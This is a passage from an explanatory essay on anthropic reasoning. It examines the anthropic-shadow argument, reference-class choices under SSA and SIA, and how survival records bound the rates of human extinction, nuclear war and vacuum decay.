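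If the world can last a third year, SIA still gives 5/14, or 35.7%, but SSA gives 39.8%. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument. Under SSA, not finding yourself in year three counts slightly in favour of worlds that end early. Both figures are well below the 50% that the no-update claim requires.

### What would bring the no-update claim back

Both examples have one planet and treat you as a draw from everyone who ever lives there. The group you are treated as drawn from is your reference class, and SSA's answers can depend heavily on it. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford could get an anthropic shadow only by assuming a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class restricted to observers at the same point in their planet's history. Commenters on Taylor's post found the same exception.

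One of them imagined a universe in which either every planet has high nuclear risk or every planet has low risk. If 100 planets all have a cold war, one survives in the high-risk universe and 90 survive in the low-risk one. If the reference class includes everyone, the chance of finding yourself after the war is 1/101 in the high-risk universe and 90/190 in the low-risk one. SSA then gives odds of about 48 to 1 for low risk, which is weaker than 90 to 1 but still a large update. If the reference class includes only people who live after the danger, your chance of finding yourself after it is 1 in either universe, so the odds stay even.

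The narrow class doesn't have this effect when there is only one planet. Under SSA, you are drawn only from worlds that contain somebody in the class, and a lone high-risk planet usually contains nobody who lives after the war. The effect also disappears if risk varies from planet to planet within one universe, because most of the survivors are then on the safer planets. The table gives the odds that your planet is low-risk, given that you live after its cold war.

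| Universe | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only people after the danger | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets, all with the same risk | 48 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Very many planets, half of each kind | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The no-update claim therefore requires the danger to be the same on every planet, as well as many planets and the narrow class. A uniform danger is plausible if it comes from a law of physics, but less plausible for nuclear war. Taylor's examples of what might set the risk include the rival powers' social systems, which would presumably differ between planets.

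### Is the narrow class arbitrary?

Crisford thinks so, and asks what the same point in history would mean on another planet. It might be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after the first language. Crisford also argues that the shadow fails Bostrom's own standard, which is to trust anthropic conclusions only if they hold across a reasonable range of reference classes. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends on an unusually inclusive class, and the shadow likewise depends on an unusually exclusive one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class that leaves out everyone who lived before a danger seems too small for a question about surviving it.

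In the discussion under Rose's post, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the shadow might still be real, and no stranger than the other puzzles in this field. Trammell expected that any principle strong enough to restore it would have stranger consequences than SSA or SIA, and he knew of nobody who had argued for such a principle.

Escaping the doomsday argument is a respectable motive for narrowing the reference class, but it only requires leaving out people who live later than we do. Restoring the no-update claim also requires leaving out people who lived before the danger, and the doomsday argument gives no reason to do that. One commenter on Taylor's post proposed a more natural-looking class, people who think about anthropics, most of whom took up the subject after the Cold War. This class leaves out earlier people only because the topic happened to become popular later, which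 seems a poor reason to discard evidence about nuclear war.

A reference class that always contains only the people alive at the same time as you has a further problem. Suppose Trammell's world has very many planets, all with the same risk. Someone who uses this class puts the chance of high risk at 1/2 in year one, and would do so again in year two if they survived. But in year one they know they are more likely to survive if the risk is low, so the best forecast to plan on giving in year two is 5/14. King's argument therefore applies to anyone who lives through the danger. Someone born in year two had no chance to plan and could still say 1/2, while a neighbour who remembers year one says 5/14. This disagreement isn't a contradiction, but it is a lot to accept for a reference class with few other advantages.

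### Close calls in many worlds

The forum essay *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends the opposite view of the Cold War by assuming that many versions of our world exist. It lists close calls such as the 1980 accident in Arkansas, when a worker dropped a wrench and a Titan II missile later exploded, throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. If four such events each had a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war, a world would avoid war only 6.25% of the time. With enough worlds, some will avoid it, and since nuclear war kills most people in the worlds where it happens, most people will live in the worlds that avoided it. The essay concludes that our survival doesn't show that the risk was low.

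But the 50% chance of war at each event is an assumption, and we want to know whether to believe it. If the chance was only 10% each time, a world would avoid war in all four events 65.6% of the time. If both kinds of world exist in equal numbers, people who have had four close calls and no war are 10.5 times as likely to live in the safer kind. The existence of many worlds can explain why some people survive a 50% risk four times, but it doesn't make it likely that our own risk was that high.

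The essay also supposes that a nuclear war would leave 5% of the population alive, which further weakens its case. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with observing that if people survive nuclear wars and rebuild, the shadow argument implies that we should expect to find traces of a past one. The set-up most favourable to the no-update claim is the 100 planets with the same risk and the narrow class. If each war there left 5% alive, about 83% of the people alive afterwards in the high-risk universe would live among ruins, compared with fewer than 1% in the low-risk universe. Finding no ruins therefore favours low risk by about 6 to 1.

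### Balls instead of people

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that reference classes of observers can settle anything. He replaces the people in the standard puzzles with balls. If a coin toss creates either one red ball or one red ball and a million blue ones, and you wake up holding a red ball, you face the same uncertainty as someone who wakes up in a red jacket. Both cases are difficult because nobody has said how the ball or the person was selected. Burock concludes that observers have no special place in this kind of inference, and that the reference class is "just not there" rather than vague.

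The substitution of balls is convincing, and King makes the same point with his lucky fedora. The claim that there is no reference class is more contentious, and it would undermine all of SSA as well as the narrow class. Burock doesn't discuss the Cold War, but one of his remarks could help a defender of the no-update claim. He writes that "I observe" is a precondition of inquiry and can't distinguish between theories, since any universe we consider must already allow for our existence. Elsewhere, though, he says that the value of evidence depends on whether the set-up guaranteed that you would see it.

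Suppose a chute lets through either 1% or 90% of balls, and the two rates are equally likely. If someone drops a single ball and it comes out, the odds are 90 to 1 that the chute has the higher rate. If they instead keep dropping balls until one comes out and then hand you that one, you learn nothing about the chute. Our survival of the Cold War would be equally uninformative only if we were like the ball in the second case. A universe full of planets might provide the repeated attempts, but only the narrow reference class guarantees that we would be among the survivors.

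## Estimating extinction rates from the historical record, 2022–2026

King's argument does not settle whether Ćirković and colleagues are right that a count of past catastrophes gives too low a rate (the frequency correction). Toby Crisford and the philosopher Teruji Thomas both tested that claim by replacing death with something harmless.

### A green sky and a quiet dog

Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. Once the inhabitants have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate, because three catastrophes, for example, are just as likely to leave the sky blue on a planet where catastrophes are common as on one where they are rare. They therefore have no reason to raise their estimate to correct for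 bias, even though planets with blue skies will on average have had fewer catastrophes than expected, whatever the true rate.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas starts with a coin example and builds up to extinction. Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times to estimate its chance of heads. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never does. In the next case, Jill lives on Mars and studies eruptions on Earth, none of which has been fatal. Eruptions correspond to heads, and fatal eruptions to barks. In the last case, Jack studies the same eruptions from Earth and would not exist if any had been fatal. Thomas argues that Jacob, Jill and Jack should all trust the observed frequency if the record is long enough.

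Suppose an eruption happens in each period with probability p, and life survives each eruption with probability q. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

Without the last factor, this is the binomial formula for k heads in n coin flips. The last factor, qᵏ, is the probability that all k eruptions spared life, or that Gemma kept quiet through k heads. It depends on the number of eruptions, which Jack has counted, but not on p. When Jack applies Bayes's rule, the likelihood of every possible rate includes the same factor qᵏ, so it cancels out and his estimate is the same as it would be for a coin.

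King's planning argument leads to the same conclusion. An agent that decides in advance what rate to state if it survives to count k eruptions will weight each rate by this same likelihood, and qᵏ drops out. The agent would therefore reject both the frequency correction and the no-update claim.

### The 5.5-fold correction

In the 2010 paper's example, the true eruption rate is 1/2 and the probability of surviving an eruption is 1/10, so survivors observe a rate of 1/11. If Jack knew that the true rate was 1/2, he should therefore expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven. It seems to follow that when he finds that rate, he should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate the true one.

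To see why he shouldn't, suppose that a billion planets have a rate of 1/2, another billion have a rate of 1/11, and all of them have a survival probability of 1/10. After 22 periods, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | Rate 1/2 | Rate 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Planets where life survives | 1,940 | 153 million |
| Planets where life survives and the record shows exactly two eruptions | 550 | 2.8 million |

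A geologist who finds two eruptions in 22 periods observes a rate of 1/11, and the odds are more than 5,000 to 1 that this is also the planet's true rate. If every such geologist multiplied the observed rate by 5.5, 550 of them would get a better estimate and 2.8 million would get a worse one.

In the table, survivors are about 79,000 times as common on the low-rate planets as on the high-rate ones. A survivor on a high-rate planet is about 15 times as likely to find a record of two eruptions, because most survivors on the low-rate planets find none. People who consider only the second ratio will take two eruptions as a sign of a high rate, and so make the correction. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is. In the earlier example of a thousand planets, the survivors did underestimate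 the rate, but only because the example gave every planet a rate of 1/2.

The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same structure. They write α for the probability of a disaster, β for the probability that it is lethal, and N for the number of occasions on which one could happen. The probability that an observer exists and sees k disasters is

[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

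The probability of surviving k disasters, (1 − β)ᵏ, doesn't depend on α. The paper plots the case of two disasters on four occasions, starting with every value of α and β equally likely. The average estimate of α is then (k + 1)/(N + 2), or 1/2, the same as for a coin that landed heads twice in four flips. Survival lowers the average estimate of β from 1/2 to 1/4. Observers who have survived two disasters should conclude that such disasters are probably less deadly than they had feared, but their survival shouldn't change their estimate of how often disasters happen.

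This separation assumes from the start that frequency and deadliness are unrelated. A geologist who already believed that frequent eruptions tend to be mild could take survival as evidence of mildness, and mildness as evidence of a higher rate. But Jacob would have to reason the same way if he believed that his dog was calmer around coins biased towards heads.

The 2010 paper's strongest claim was that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that nobody survives. For these events q is 0, and Jack can only find an empty record. The likelihood of a rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a long record is tiny unless p is close to 0. Thomas compares Jack to someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. In both cases, the observed frequency of zero is probably a slight underestimate because no rate can be lower than zero, but this has nothing to do with survival.

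### Should survivors use a different likelihood?

Jonas Moss's first objection to Crisford was that the green-sky calculation takes a bird's-eye view that we don't have. Moss said that to make the analogy fair, we should imagine worms that can't live under a green sky. The worms should use the probability of their record given that the sky is blue, which means dividing the likelihood by (1 − p + pq)ⁿ, the probability of surviving all n periods.

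That divisor does depend on p, so the cancellation fails. For two eruptions in 22 periods, with a survival probability q of 1/10, the worm's-eye likelihood is highest at p = 1/2, which restores the full 5.5-fold correction. If q is 0, the likelihood is 1 for every p below 1, so the record provides no information about p.

Moss defended the division with a case in which it is clearly right. Someone outside the universe keeps sampling worlds until one has a blue sky, then shows you that world's record. Crisford replied that our own situation is very different, at least if there is only one world, because nobody was going to keep trying until an inhabited planet turned up. Moss conceded after Crisford's test with two guns, adding as a further reason that a worm that gives a green sky a probability of zero can't ask whether the sky might turn green tomorrow. Moss later withdrew the original comment's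 arguments in a note at the top.

Thomas draws a similar distinction using diets. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which Thomas cites, describes the anthropic shadow as a form of survivorship bias, but only the first researcher's sample has that bias.

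### Knowing the chance and knowing who you are

The most contentious step in Thomas's argument is the one from Jacob to Jill. Gemma's barking doesn't affect how many people ever live, but a fatal eruption does, and under some theories, the number of people can change what you should believe about a chance event. In the example of the red and blue jackets, someone who uses SSA and sees that their jacket is red becomes 10/11 confident that a fair coin landed heads. Thomas rules this out with the premise that if you know who you are and that a coin is fair, and have no inside information about how it landed, your confidence in heads should be 1/2.

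The premise implies that for the person in the red jacket to say 1/2 once the lights are on, they must have said 1/11 in the dark, when they knew the coin was fair but not which person they were. Thomas accepts this. He finds it compelling to match your confidence to known chances in normal situations, and when you have no idea who you are, which he considers bizarre, he is content to "let the chips fall where they may". In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) defends the premise at length as a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that your credences should usually match the chances you know.

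The step from Jill to Jack seems much safer to me. They can share all their evidence about Earth's history, including the fact that one of them is Jack and the other is Jill. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack", and I find it hard to see why that should favour frequent eruptions.

Rejecting the premise doesn't restore the frequency correction either. Using SSA with a reference class of everyone who ever lives gives what Crisford describes as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument. The method in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* would have a similar effect, since its likelihood multiplies the probability that the reasoner exists by the probability of picking that reasoner out of all observers. The evidence that Moss's likelihood divides out therefore remains. Removing it requires the narrow reference class and the many planets with a shared rate that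 the no-update claim also required.

When Rose shared Thomas's paper in September 2024, Crisford commented that its central claim was exactly what the 2022 post had tried to say. Scott Alexander asked how the claim fitted with the fact that most planets can't support life, which we would never guess from looking at our own. Trammell answered that the longer Earth's record grows, the stronger the evidence that Earth is hospitable, but that extending that conclusion to other planets would be a mistake.

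In April 2026 Stafforini's online bibliography still listed the paper as a 2024 publication of Thomas's institute, with no journal named. No published reply by Ćirković, Sandberg, Bostrom or Ord is known, although Thomas thanks Ord for comments on the paper.

### Two estimates without the correction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined. They assumed a constant annual rate r, which makes the probability of surviving t years e⁻ʳᵗ. *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 10% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the true rate is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

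Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then considered whether selection had biased their estimate. If humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, anyone able to study the record would have to find a long one. So they recalculated the likelihood given that humanity survived long enough to produce observers, using four models of how observers arise. If observers arise by a single chance step, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step, because at high extinction rates the few species that produced observers would mostly have done so very early and would find a short record. The bounds break down only if observers need a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. They thought this implausible, and noted that some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour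 became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas thinks the original bounds hold even under the fixed-time model. The recalculation assumes that humanity survived to produce observers, but that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. We know that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and that observers have appeared by now. The probability of both is e⁻ʳᵗ multiplied by the probability that observers appear within t years if humanity lasts that long. This second factor doesn't depend on r, so it drops out as qᵏ did.

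Anyone who rejects Thomas's premise can still check the bounds against species whose extinction would not have prevented us from existing. Fossil estimates of the typical extinction rate for a mammal species go up to 1.8 per million years, well below 1 in 87,000 a year. Similarly, if humans had survived the Toba eruption only by extraordinary luck, other large mammals should show signs of damage. Most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans are possible exceptions.

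In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid using survival as evidence. Their hardest case was vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. If it were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and they calculated that a date this late would have a probability below 5% if sterilizing events were typically less than 2.5 billion years apart.

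Thomas gets a stronger result from the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The probability of that is below 5% unless the typical time until one reaches us is at least 4.5 billion years. Trying to remove a bias had meant discarding good evidence. This simpler method also avoids an objection in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a December 2005 comment arguing that we can't use that date to learn about most kinds of catastrophe. For example, a disaster that strikes only existing planets gives early planets no advantage over late ones.

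King's argument partly supports Hut and Rees's case that colliders are safe. The absence of vacuum decay is evidence, but it rules out only natural rates above about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Ćirković and colleagues were right that survival can't establish a figure like 10⁻⁵⁰, but the reason is the shortness of the 13.7-billion-year record rather than an anthropic shadow. Any tighter limit has to come from physics. If nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, as Tegmark and Bostrom assume, the annual risk from colliders is below about 2 × 10⁻¹³. According to the December 2005 comment, the evidence supports a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

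### How little a short record excludes

By the same arithmetic, the chance of surviving t years at a constant annual extinction rate r falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so t years of survival exclude rates above about 3/t at the 95% level. (The probability that the rate is below 3/t also depends on what you believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.) For the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the limit is 1 in 67,000 a year. For the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons in 1945, it is 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving the next century would be about 2.5%. Survival since 1945 is evidence against a risk that high, but it isn't enough to tell whether the annual risk is 1% or one in a million.

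The longer record doesn't help us estimate the risk from a new danger. Suppose the natural risk of extinction has always been one in a million a year, and weapons invented in 1945 added a risk of 1% a year. Humanity's chance of lasting from its origin to today would be about 36%, compared with 82% without the added risk. Survival therefore favours the hypothesis of no added risk by only 2.2 to 1, and all of that evidence comes from the last 81 years.

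Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or declined. Even natural risks can increase, since a disease that once would have killed a single isolated population can now travel by air. But anyone who puts the chance of human extinction from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous. For nuclear war, the researchers use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, even the lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk.
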